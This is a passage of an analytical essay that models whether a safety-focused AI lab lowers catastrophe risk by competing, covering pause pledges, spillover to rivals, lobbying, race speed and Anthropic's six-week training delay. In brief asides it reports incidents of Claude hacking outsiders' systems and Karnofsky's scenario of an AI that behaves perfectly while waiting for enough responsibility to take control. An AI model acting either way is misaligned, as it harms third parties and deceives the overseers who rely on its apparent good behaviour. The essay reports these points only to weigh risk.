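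The case for making a pause conditional follows from p × m. A lab that stops while others continue gives them its chance of being first. If A is careful half the time and hurries the other half, it removes 1.35 points on average. If a pledge forced A out of the race whenever it would otherwise have hurried, it would remove only 0.75 points, because it would contribute nothing in half the races. On these numbers, Anthropic was right to drop a promise that could have forced it out of the race.

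Even if a promise only slowed A down, so that A stayed careful in every race and had a 10% chance of winning, A would remove 1.5 points, which is better than 1.35. Breaking the promise would make sense only if A's margin when hurrying was above 3.75 points. Outsiders can't check that margin, and a lab that is losing a race has a strong incentive to overestimate it.

The retreat looks like the convergence in Polborn's model, since four competitors loosened the same kind of restriction. But the convergence is far from complete. Anthropic's safety framework still had the highest grade in that area after the change, a B−, and the company has since delayed a training run on its own initiative (see "When is the benefit larger than the cost of a faster race?").

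Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. According to the institute, in each case this support is conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical terms that others can verify. No company has agreed to go first. The proposals also don't define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

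### Can a lab spend its lead on safety?

A defender of the careful lab can reply that a lab with a lead of several months (Karnofsky's large success) can slow down to make its system safe and still finish first. If the careful lab usually wins because it is well ahead, its margin should be larger in the races it wins than in those it loses.

The formula of Armstrong and colleagues implies a minimum length for such a lead. Complete safety requires a lead at least as large as the enmity, in units of what complete safety costs. Converted into time, this becomes:

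lead needed = enmity × the delay that full precautions would cause

If full precautions would delay a lab by twelve months, it needs a lead of twelve months at an enmity of 1, six months at 0.5 and about two and a half at 0.2. The leading American companies are less than three months apart (see "How can a lab's chance of being first be estimated?"), so only the lead of two and a half months is within reach. At an enmity of 0.5, a three-month lead would be enough for half of full safety.

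Tan's learning curve gives a less demanding answer because it doesn't insist on complete safety. If twelve months of research bring the risk down to 15%, every further 4.4 months cut it in half. A lab that starts from its rivals' 30% would need these leads:

| Target risk | Extra months of safety research |
|---|---|
| 15% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 11 |
| 1% | 21.5 |

The twelve-month figure is invented, and the whole table scales with it. If thousands of AI systems could do the safety research at ten times the usual speed, A could get from 30% to 15% in two weeks. If Lifland is right that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, no lab has anything close to the lead it needs. So anyone who says a lab will use its lead for safety should also say how long the safety work will take.

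The lab also has to know that it is ahead. Tan expects a leader to put safety first if reliable monitoring shows that its rival can't deploy anything for a long time. The danger returns as the rival catches up, because a lab that thinks it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system in desperation. If the leader slows down, the rival catches up sooner.

A lab must divide its lead between making its own system safe and using that system to protect the world from the next one, and none of the three models includes this tradeoff. Suppose A wins with a 15% risk and enough time left to give it a decisiveness of 0.8. In the earlier model with a single rival, the risk of catastrophe is then 20.1%. If A spent more of its lead on testing, it might cut its own risk to 10% but have so little time left that its decisiveness fell to 0.5. The risk of catastrophe would then rise to 23.5%, even though A's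 system was safer.

A shorter lead would be enough if a lab lost less by coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing agreement to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Every company promises in advance to give part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The companies then compete for a smaller private prize, which affects their choices in the same way as lower enmity. If they pledged half the prize, and considered that half going to good causes only 20% as bad as a catastrophe, their effective enmity would fall by 44%. A lab that had needed a six-month lead would then need only three months and ten days.

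Bova and colleagues found that companies often gain by joining such an agreement before any of them has a clear lead, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. They also found that companies rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. But a winner with a powerful enough system might be able to ignore the courts, so its rivals would have to trust it to pay.

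## What can a safer lab change without being first?

Lab A could still make its rivals' systems safer in the three races in four that it loses. A rival might copy A's safety methods, obey a law that A helped to pass, or act on a warning that A published. The calculation so far assumes that A has no such effect, so if the first system decides everything, it gives A no credit for the races it loses.

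*Spillover*, or s, is the reduction in risk from rivals' systems that A causes without being first. Adding it to the formula gives:

risk removed = p × m + (1 − p) × s

Suppose A's influence lowers its rivals' risk from 30% to 28%, so s is 2 points. Rivals win 75% of races, so this influence lowers overall risk by 1.5 points, on top of the 3.75 points A removes by winning. In 400 races, A prevents 21 catastrophes instead of 15, and the additional six are in races it loses.

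Losing well matters as much as winning when the two parts of the formula are equal. For A, that happens when s is 5 points. A lab with a smaller chance of being first needs much less:

| Chance of being first (p) | Removed by winning | Removed by a 2-point spillover | Spillover needed to match winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 points | 1.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 10% | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 1.7 points |
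| 25% | 3.75 points | 1.5 points | 5 points |
| 40% | 6 points | 1.2 points | 10 points |

If s reached 15 points, the rivals would be as safe as A and it wouldn't matter who won.

The margin in this formula is the gap between A's risk and the risk its rivals would have had without A. Anyone comparing the labs today would see a gap of only 13 points, because A has already made its rivals safer, and would estimate A's benefit at 3.25 points instead of 5.25. A lab whose methods spread widely will therefore stand out less in safety rankings while doing more good. But a lab that was never much safer than its rivals, and has no influence on them, would also show a small gap.

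A's effect also depends on which rivals it influences. In the earlier example with two unequal rivals, B is fairly careful and has a 25% chance of being first, while C is careless and has a 50% chance. If one of them copies a method that cuts its own risk by 4 points, A removes an extra point of overall risk if the copier is B and two if it is C. C's adoption would help more, but B seems more likely to adopt the method.

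### Methods that rivals can copy

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in early 2025. That July, in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he explained how he thought the company could help. He was most excited about taking a promising safety measure, finding and fixing all the ways it breaks, and making it cheap enough for competitors to adopt. He compared this to solar power, which needed subsidised research before it could compete with coal.

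Karnofsky had seen a similar approach work in farming. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy asked food companies to promise to use only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He guessed that companies had kept about half of these promises, maybe more. He expected AI companies to resist protests better than food companies do, but thought they might need less pushing because they already compete for staff by claiming to care about safety. That competition gives a responsible company a second way to influence its rivals. If it recruits better people, they have a reason to become more responsible too, and they may invent safety measures of their own.

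Karnofsky's clearest example of a method that spread is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and is now common across the industry. But he acknowledged that some people see it as a commercial innovation that makes AI more useful and does little for safety. This is a problem for any attempt to reduce risk by spreading methods, because rivals are quickest to copy profitable ones, which they would probably have found anyway. If a rival would have invented a method a year later, the safer lab's version reduces the risk only in races that end within that year.

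Safety policies have spread too. In 2023, Karnofsky worked with Paul Christiano and METR on the idea behind Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Almost every leading AI company now has such a policy, including xAI. This is good evidence that companies copy each other's practices, but weaker evidence that a frontier lab has to start the process, since METR is an outside group. Companies have also been better at copying the policies than at keeping to them. As described above, four later weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause.

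A more recent case shows how hard it is to assign credit. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR had just spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. OpenAI may have followed Anthropic's example, or both companies may have responded to the same public alarm and the same persistent evaluators. A proposed deal for the two companies to test each other's models collapsed after reaching the contracts stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

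Interviewing Karnofsky, Wiblin raised the weakest-link problem that even if several companies copied Anthropic's methods, the most reckless company might still cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky agreed that this was a serious objection if nobody copied the methods. If most leading companies did, he expected their AI systems to help contain the bad ones, just as police forces usually keep order although criminals follow fewer rules. He thought the side with 90% of the resources should normally win. That is reasonable if the careless companies are behind. But if one of them builds the decisive system first, everyone else's resources come too late, and Karnofsky said that in that case "we do have a problem".

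### From company policy to law

A law can apply to companies that would never copy a safer lab voluntarily. Karnofsky saw no way to get the risk really low without government policy. A frontier company can help by trying a rule on itself first, so that lawmakers know it is workable.

SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Companies had already written such frameworks voluntarily, so the law made an existing practice mandatory.

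Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the law among the company's achievements. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published a list of nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or political goodwill, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "played a key role in SB53" when regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically dangerous. He added that the company had argued for a stronger version, but that many others were involved and "we were not the limiting factor" in how strong the law became.

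His last remark clears Anthropic of weakening the law, but it also suggests that other people's decisions determined what passed. Outsiders can use this route too, since Calvin's own organisation was one of the bill's sponsors. Karnofsky thought that nonprofits have the advantage of seeming more neutral, while politicians listen to companies because they want to know how a rule will affect business. A company that says it can operate under a rule makes it harder for its competitors to call the rule unworkable.

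A therefore gets credit for only part of a law's effect. Suppose a law lowers every rival's risk by one point, and A's support raises its chance of passing from 60% to 80%. A's expected contribution to s is then 0.2 points. Because rivals win three-quarters of races, this removes 0.15 points of risk, the same amount as one extra point of winning chance did in the original calculation. That would make some lobbying worthwhile, but it is a small part of 3.75 points.

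Lobbying can also make s negative. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought the bill was stronger than a competing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some of what the company eventually wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that this is a poor defence because a draft from a leading company becomes the starting point for negotiations.

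In a December post, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in Chinese, Amodei later conceded that the clause overriding state law was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill. He promised to support mandatory testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and federal rules that mainly serve as a minimum for the states. He also denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. Its record on SB 53 supports him to some extent, but the leaked draft shows why we can't assume that a company's influence on the law is a benefit. If A's lobbying raised its rivals' risk by 5 points, it would cancel the entire benefit of A winning.

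### Warnings and published research

Governments may not act until they see convincing evidence of danger. Karnofsky thought new evidence was the most likely cause of a sudden change in political will, and he expected little from more warnings by worried people. He said he told everyone he could that the situation was terrifying, but it didn't seem to have much effect.

A frontier lab has evidence that outsiders lack, because it can study models before their release and see what millions of people do with them afterwards. Amodei reports that Anthropic has detected and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Only the company running a model is likely to notice such an attempt. Karnofsky valued this source of evidence because it doesn't require competitors to copy anything.

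But the company that holds the evidence has reasons to play it down. One of Calvin's complaints was about a letter to Congress on incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders' systems. Anthropic blamed a faulty setup rather than a problem with Claude's goals. It later backed away from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. An outside evaluator has less reason to choose the reassuring explanation, but it depends on companies for access, as METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic showed.

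A safer lab may sometimes have no misbehavior to report. Karnofsky pointed out that an AI planning to take control might do best to behave perfectly and wait while people give it more and more responsibility. To the lab, such a system would look like an excellent product, and the best evidence of danger it could find might be suspicious signs in the model's internal workings. Such signs are less likely to alarm a government than an actual attack.

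Publishing safety research is the route that depends least on being a frontier lab. Universities and nonprofits can study open-weight models, and Karnofsky's interview includes dozens of projects, many of them possible outside a frontier lab. But researchers inside a frontier lab can test their ideas on more capable models and learn how much a method costs in a real product. OpenAI's 2018 charter said the company expected to publish less of its research in general but considered sharing safety research increasingly important.

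Published safety research changes a rival's system only if someone there reads the paper, argues for the method and gets the computing power to use it. Karnofsky suggested that eight or nine out of ten talented people who care about safety should join the most responsible company they can find, with one or two going elsewhere. Wiblin worried about any company left with nobody to argue for adopting effective methods that require few resources. If A hires the people who would have done this work at B and C, it may produce better research but have less effect on B's and C's systems.

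### Does influence require a place at the frontier?

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the industry's standard by showing that responsible development is possible. In his reply to Calvin, he wrote that he had learned repeatedly that the forces behind this race are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

If he is right, s depends partly on p. Suppose A's spillover grows in proportion to its chance of being first, from nothing at 0% to 2 points at 25%. Raising A's chance from 25% to 26% then removes 0.19 points of risk, compared with 0.13 if the spillover is fixed at 2 points. A therefore has more reason to compete than the original 0.15 implied if its spillover grows with its chance of being first, but less if the spillover is fixed.

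Some influence does require advanced models. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that a small group of partners could use them for cyber defence in the meantime. A lab can give defenders a head start like this only if its models are better than the ones attackers can get. By October, Anthropic judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was nearly as good as Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the head start was short. Amodei thinks that by delaying the release, Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

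His list is weaker evidence that rivals follow. Several items, such as the strict biological safeguards and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, affect only Anthropic's own models and customers. They show that the company will accept commercial disadvantages for safety, which supports the case for a large m. They matter for s only if competitors do the same, but Amodei says that some rivals market their products by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are.

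A lab can also be at the frontier without being first. The three leading American companies are less than three months apart, so all of them can study advanced models, attract talented staff and get politicians to listen. Amodei's argument gives a lab a reason to stay close to the leaders, but little reason to insist on beating them. Calvin also criticised Anthropic for a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Taken literally, the comment means that s is zero for every lab except the winner, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of raising everyone's standards.

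Carlsmith's defence of Anthropic rests more on influence than on victory. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives examples of good actions that frontier labs are especially well placed to take:

- setting good industry norms
- sharing alignment research and demonstrations of alarming behaviour
- telling the public and decision-makers what is happening
- supporting the right regulations and pauses
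- using AI to do a great deal of alignment research at the right time.

A lab could do all of this and still come second. Carlsmith's first-pass view is that the value of such actions outweighs the harm Anthropic does by intensifying the race and speeding up AI (see "When is the benefit larger than the cost of a faster race?").

He holds that view with a lot of doubt. He is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these things when they would seriously damage its business, and the most valuable ones, such as supporting a pause, may be the most damaging. The Mythos delay is some reassurance, though a company can accept losing part of its lead much more easily than going out of business. He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should leave the race and turn to advocacy and published research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so. He worries, too, that Anthropic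 already employs too many of the people who work on AI safety. He counts this among the reasons the company might do net harm, and accepts that he makes the problem slightly worse by joining.

One reader commented that the post seemed to be a complete justification for *not* working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and answers differently. Neither Carlsmith nor Amodei estimates how much safer any rival has become because of Anthropic, which is the number needed to calculate s.

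Outsiders are a useful comparison. An advocacy group or research institute that lowered every lab's risk by 2 points would lower the overall risk by the same amount, without building anything dangerous. With the same influence on its rivals, A lowers it by 5.25 points, but most of that comes from the cases where A wins. If influence is the main argument for A, its defenders need to show that A has much more influence than the same people and money would have outside the race.

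### The promise to stop competing

Besides setting an example, a lab that is losing could stop racing and help the leader. OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its 2018 charter because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

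Suppose A makes the same promise and B is about to win. A's researchers bring their methods to B and reduce its risk from 20% to A's own 15%. A's full safety advantage then applies in the 25% of races that B wins, which lowers the overall risk by 1.25 percentage points. B can also slow down because A is no longer chasing it, so the benefit may be larger.

The promise would do nothing when C is about to win, because C is not a safety-conscious project and A would keep racing against it. A's help could cut C's 35% risk by up to 20 percentage points. Helping C might be worthwhile if C really adopted A's methods, but it might just help a careless lab finish sooner. The charter doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to decide which projects deserve help, and a company in a close race can easily persuade itself that its competitor doesn't qualify. It is also unclear who should help whom when three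 labs are almost level.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the promise, so it would be unwise to rely on it. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, reports that they don't mention stepping aside for another project. Instead, OpenAI says in them that it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) described the new principles as the guide to its work in its public policy agenda. But it has not openly withdrawn the promise, and the 2018 charter is still on its website with the clause intact.

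Keeping such a promise could also create legal trouble, since competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing not to compete. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. In one, Amodei said that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust exemption. In another, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company would not wait for one.

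## When is the benefit larger than the cost of a faster race?

Lab A's presence may make the race faster by attracting more investment to the industry, giving other labs discoveries to copy, and leading rivals to release sooner because A is close behind them. If everyone then has less time to make AI safe, the risk rises no matter who wins.

The *acceleration cost*, d, is that rise in risk. It applies to A's own system as well as its rivals', because A has less time too. If rivals' risk would have been 30% without A, it is now 30% − m + d when A wins and 30% − s + d when a rival wins. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives:

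net reduction in risk = p × m + (1 − p) × s − d

The margin applies only in the races A wins and the spillover only in the races it loses, but d, the risk added by a faster race, applies in all of them. If d is one percentage point, it adds four catastrophes in 400 races, one in the races A wins and three in the races it loses, so A prevents 11 on balance instead of 15. If d is 3.75 points, A prevents none on balance. If d is 5 points, there are five more catastrophes than there would have been without A.

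A lab with no spillover therefore needs 1/p points of safety margin to pay for each point of acceleration. That is four points for a lab with a 25% chance of being first and ten points for a lab with a 10% chance. The next table shows the largest d that still leaves a gain:

| Chance of being first (p) | m = 5, s = 0 | m = 5, s = 2 | m = 15, s = 0 | m = 15, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 2.3 points | 1.5 points | 3.3 points |
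| 25% | 1.25 points | 2.75 points | 3.75 points | 5.25 points |
| 40% | 2 points | 3.2 points | 6 points | 7.2 points |

A lab that is unlikely to win, has a small safety advantage, and has no influence on its rivals can justify almost no acceleration. A spillover of two points raises its limit from 0.5 to 2.3 points, so people who defend such a lab have to argue that it influences its rivals.

The limits are lower if later systems can also cause the catastrophe. In the earlier example with a single rival and a decisiveness of 0.8, A's presence lowered the risk by only 0.9 points if nobody would have taken its place. That A would do more harm than good if it sped up the race enough to add one point of risk.

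Nobody has measured d, and it varies by decision. For founding a lab, d includes everything rivals did in response over many years. For keeping the lab open, it includes only their responses from now on, and for one engineer's decision to join, it is a tiny part of that.

### How hard should a careful lab push?

A lab can't choose p and d separately. If it buys more chips, hires more researchers or releases its models earlier, it improves its chance of being first, but it also gives its rivals a reason to do the same. Suppose A is considering one more unit of effort, and its margin and spillover would stay the same:

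change in net benefit = (rise in p) × (m − s) − (rise in d)

When A wins a race that a rival would have won, the benefit is the margin minus the spillover, because there is no longer a rival's winning system for A to make safer. With a margin of 15 points and a spillover of 2, each extra point of winning chance lowers risk by 0.13 points. A should keep pushing only while gaining that extra point adds less than 0.13 points to everyone's risk by speeding up the race. If the extra effort takes people away from safety work, A should stop sooner, because its margin shrinks too. With a 25% chance of being first, each point of margin it loses adds 0.25 points of risk.

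A lab's presence may do more good than harm overall even if its most recent burst of effort was harmful on balance. A lab that should never have been founded may still be right to carry on if most of the harm from its founding is already done and stopping wouldn't undo it.

### Staying near the front without leading

Karnofsky's condition that a careful lab release nothing more advanced than its competitors already had suggests a strategy of staying near the front but not ahead. The numbers in this table are invented, with a margin of 15 points throughout:

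| A's position | p | s | Benefit before acceleration | d | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 5% | 1 | 1.7 points | 0.2 | 1.5 points |
| Close behind the leader | 20% | 2 | 4.6 points | 1.6 | 3.0 points |
| Level with the leader | 30% | 2 | 5.9 points | 3.0 | 2.9 points |
| Clearly ahead | 45% | 2 | 7.85 points | 6.0 | 1.85 points |

On these numbers, A should stay close behind. Drawing level would add 1.3 points of benefit but 1.4 points of cost. If the cost of a clear lead were 4.5 points instead of 6, however, A's net benefit there would be 3.35 points, and leading would be the best choice. Staying close behind makes sense only if the acceleration cost rises steeply near the front of the race.

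A leading lab may speed up the race more than one slightly behind, because the leader shows everyone what is possible and forces them to match it, while the lab behind sells customers something they can already get elsewhere. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that leading gives his "Race to the Top" more force, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He calls this a real tension that Anthropic has handled imperfectly. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

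He also denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". As an example of how it works instead, he asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This argument relies on responsible practices spreading to other companies and depends little on the benefit of winning.

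If influence is the main benefit, though, the case for leading is weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and that this leads other companies to do both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the race to the top doesn't justify the race to superintelligence, particularly since a lab can race to the top from second place or a tie.

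But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a strong competitor just behind the leader also makes the leader's system more dangerous, because the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. The harm from speeding up the race might then be greatest when the labs are nearly level, which would make a close second one of the worst positions. That position is also hard to hold on purpose, because labs can't see each other's unreleased models and a company that sets out to follow may end up in front. Anthropic held back the first Claude in 2022 and now shares the lead.

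A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) argues that a lab that wants to develop AI safely before someone else does it unsafely should move neither too fast nor slower than everyone else. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly and a 60% chance if a competitor does. The commenter concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet. If Anthropic has a 25% chance of being first, this 20-point difference means that its participation lowers the overall risk by 5 points. The commenter's conclusion holds if Anthropic's continued racing adds less than 5 points to everyone's risk. That threshold is somewhat higher if Anthropic also has a good influence on its rivals.

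### Why companies race too fast

A lab that cared only about total risk would stop speeding up when going any faster did as much harm as good. A company also wants to win the market, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much faster this makes the race.

Three equally capable labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. One lab then wins a commercial prize, and every year of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any lab's system wipes out all three companies.

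A slower race reduces the danger by letting labs learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability, but increases it by exposing them for longer to the dangerous systems they already have. With Gan's numbers, the learning effect is stronger, since a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
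|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule sets the same research share for every lab, at the level that gives the labs the highest combined payoff. That payoff excludes the public's losses, so even this slow pace is in the labs' own interest. Even a share of 0.06% eventually allows a lot of research, because the labs' computing power doubles every six months in the model.

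To see why the labs don't choose this pace by themselves, consider what one more month of delay is worth to them. Gan adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole race to get a cumulative hazard. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers this sum by at least 0.0025, which makes up for getting their money a month later. A racing lab demands a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much:

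- 0.0025 is for the later payoff, as before.
- 0.005 is there because a lab that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger, while its payoff still comes a full month later.
- 0.075 is for the better chance of winning the prize that it gives up.

The prize for arriving early accounts for most of the gap between racing and the common rule. When Gan removes it, the three labs slow down by themselves and the risk falls from 75% to 12%. But the prize and the shared danger reinforce each other, so the share attributed to the prize depends on which of the two Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, that share is 65%.

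Gan then lets one lab restrain itself while its two rivals do whatever is best for them:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three follow the same rule | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint lowers the risk from 75% to 57%. That is a large benefit for one company to produce alone, though Gan emphasises how small it is compared with what a common rule achieves. Most of the fall comes from the restrained lab's own system being less dangerous. By Gan's formula, the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals kept their research at 50%, so their slowing down accounts for only about 4 of the 18 percentage points.

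The rivals' response also depends on how much the prize is worth compared with what a company keeps after losing. If the prize is relatively large, rivals slow down when one lab does, but if it is smaller, they speed up. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary, so rivals don't respond to a small act of restraint and slow down only after a large one.

The model gives two very different values for d. Going from two racing labs to three raises the risk by 22 points, entirely through speed, because Gan holds the total danger at any given pace constant regardless of the number of labs. But under this assumption each lab carries half of the danger when there are two labs and a third when there are three, so two labs already have more reason to be cautious. The restraint result avoids that problem and puts the effect on the rivals at about 4 points. Neither number belongs in A's balance, since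 both come from a scenario in which racing carries a 75% risk. But they show how much d depends on whether a new lab adds danger or only takes over some of the danger from others.

Safer methods can also make labs race faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive for everyone, labs put more into capability research, and the faster race cancels 26% to 34% of the gain in safety. If A published a method that would otherwise make its rivals two points safer, they might become only 1.3 to 1.5 points safer. Gan expects the same problem with the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, which calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed.

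Publishing capability discoveries, on the other hand, could slow the race. In Gan's model, if every lab published every capability finding immediately, no lab could get ahead and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real publications come late and leave things out, and foreign competitors read them too, so a leak from one lab is more likely to help others catch up. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* treats leaked research as one way Anthropic might speed up its competitors.

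These figures are illustrative and don't estimate any real company's behaviour. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of the competition so that racing labs choose to spend 50% on research. If the racing risk were 25%, the common rule would lower it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If time produced no safety knowledge, delay would only prolong the danger and no lab would have a reason to slow down. The labs also can't change pace partway through. They are all equally careful, so the model contains no safety margin and can help assess the cost side of A's balance but not the benefit.

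### More labs and more money

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk but delays AGI. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. In Gan's model, every new lab has its own computing power, so the reasons extra competitors are dangerous are partly different in the two models.

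Even though A is careful, its entry has this cost if A is an extra competitor, but not if it replaces another lab, because the number of competitors then stays the same. The cost therefore depends on whether there would have been one fewer lab without A, just as the benefit depends on who would have won without A.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all keep racing even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan's "suicide region" has the same logic.

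Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If the number of firms is below the critical number, the extra money also makes AGI safer, because firms can afford more safety work along with more speed, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous. A careful lab that attracts new investors to the industry could therefore help or harm, depending on how many firms are already racing. We can't tell from the model whether today's industry is above or below the critical number.

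The economists are more hopeful than Gan about restraint. According to UChicago Harris, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. They also find that a government project that put safety first could make private companies more cautious. Such a project is the closest thing in either model to a lab like A, but unlike A, it doesn't need customers or investors. Rivals would find a commitment from A convincing only if they believed A would keep it while losing money, and Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to pause.

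Restraint may also have to come early. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background, and disaster is possible whenever the leading system is ahead of it. When the firms are level, both pause if they are slightly past the safe limit but race if they are far past it. If real companies behave like this, a little more acceleration could take them past the point where they would still agree to stop, a harm that a smooth estimate of d would leave out.

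### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic gave a small real-world example of restraint in November 2026, when it postponed the pretraining of its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

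Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two to three days later, although Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Both views can be right because the new model will arrive about six weeks late, but Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods and existing models in the meantime and use what they learn when the training run starts.

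How much safety a lab like A must gain to justify a delay depends heavily on whether it loses two or three days or the full six weeks. If A has a 25% chance of being first and uncertainty about the race (σ) is six months, losing two or three days lowers its chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. The delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from A's own system by just 0.16 points. If A loses the full six weeks, its chance drops to about 21%, and the delay has to cut that risk by 2.9 points. In both cases, any slowing of the whole race would be a further benefit.

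It is tempting to use the same estimate as a measure of d. If Anthropic can stop its largest training run for six weeks and delay the danger by only two or three days, perhaps it has little effect on the pace of AI. That doesn't follow, for several reasons:

- Anthropic stopped one activity. It kept its researchers, its computing power and its current models, and it went on using them.
- Its competitors still had a powerful rival to worry about. OpenAI has no reason to relax over a company that will be back in January.
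- Six weeks is too short for investors to move their money or for researchers to change careers, and a lab's existence affects both over many years.
- When several labs are nearly level, delaying one of them hardly changes the date on which the first of them reaches dangerous capability. This would be true even if that lab had spent years making all the others faster.

The delay is also an imperfect test of how rivals respond. One commenter on the forum post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished training a group of models and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another replied that a false announcement would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The commenter who defended the middle course believed that OpenAI had also had to slow down about as much that autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, the order of the companies may not have changed much,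 but Anthropic's example didn't cause OpenAI to slow down.

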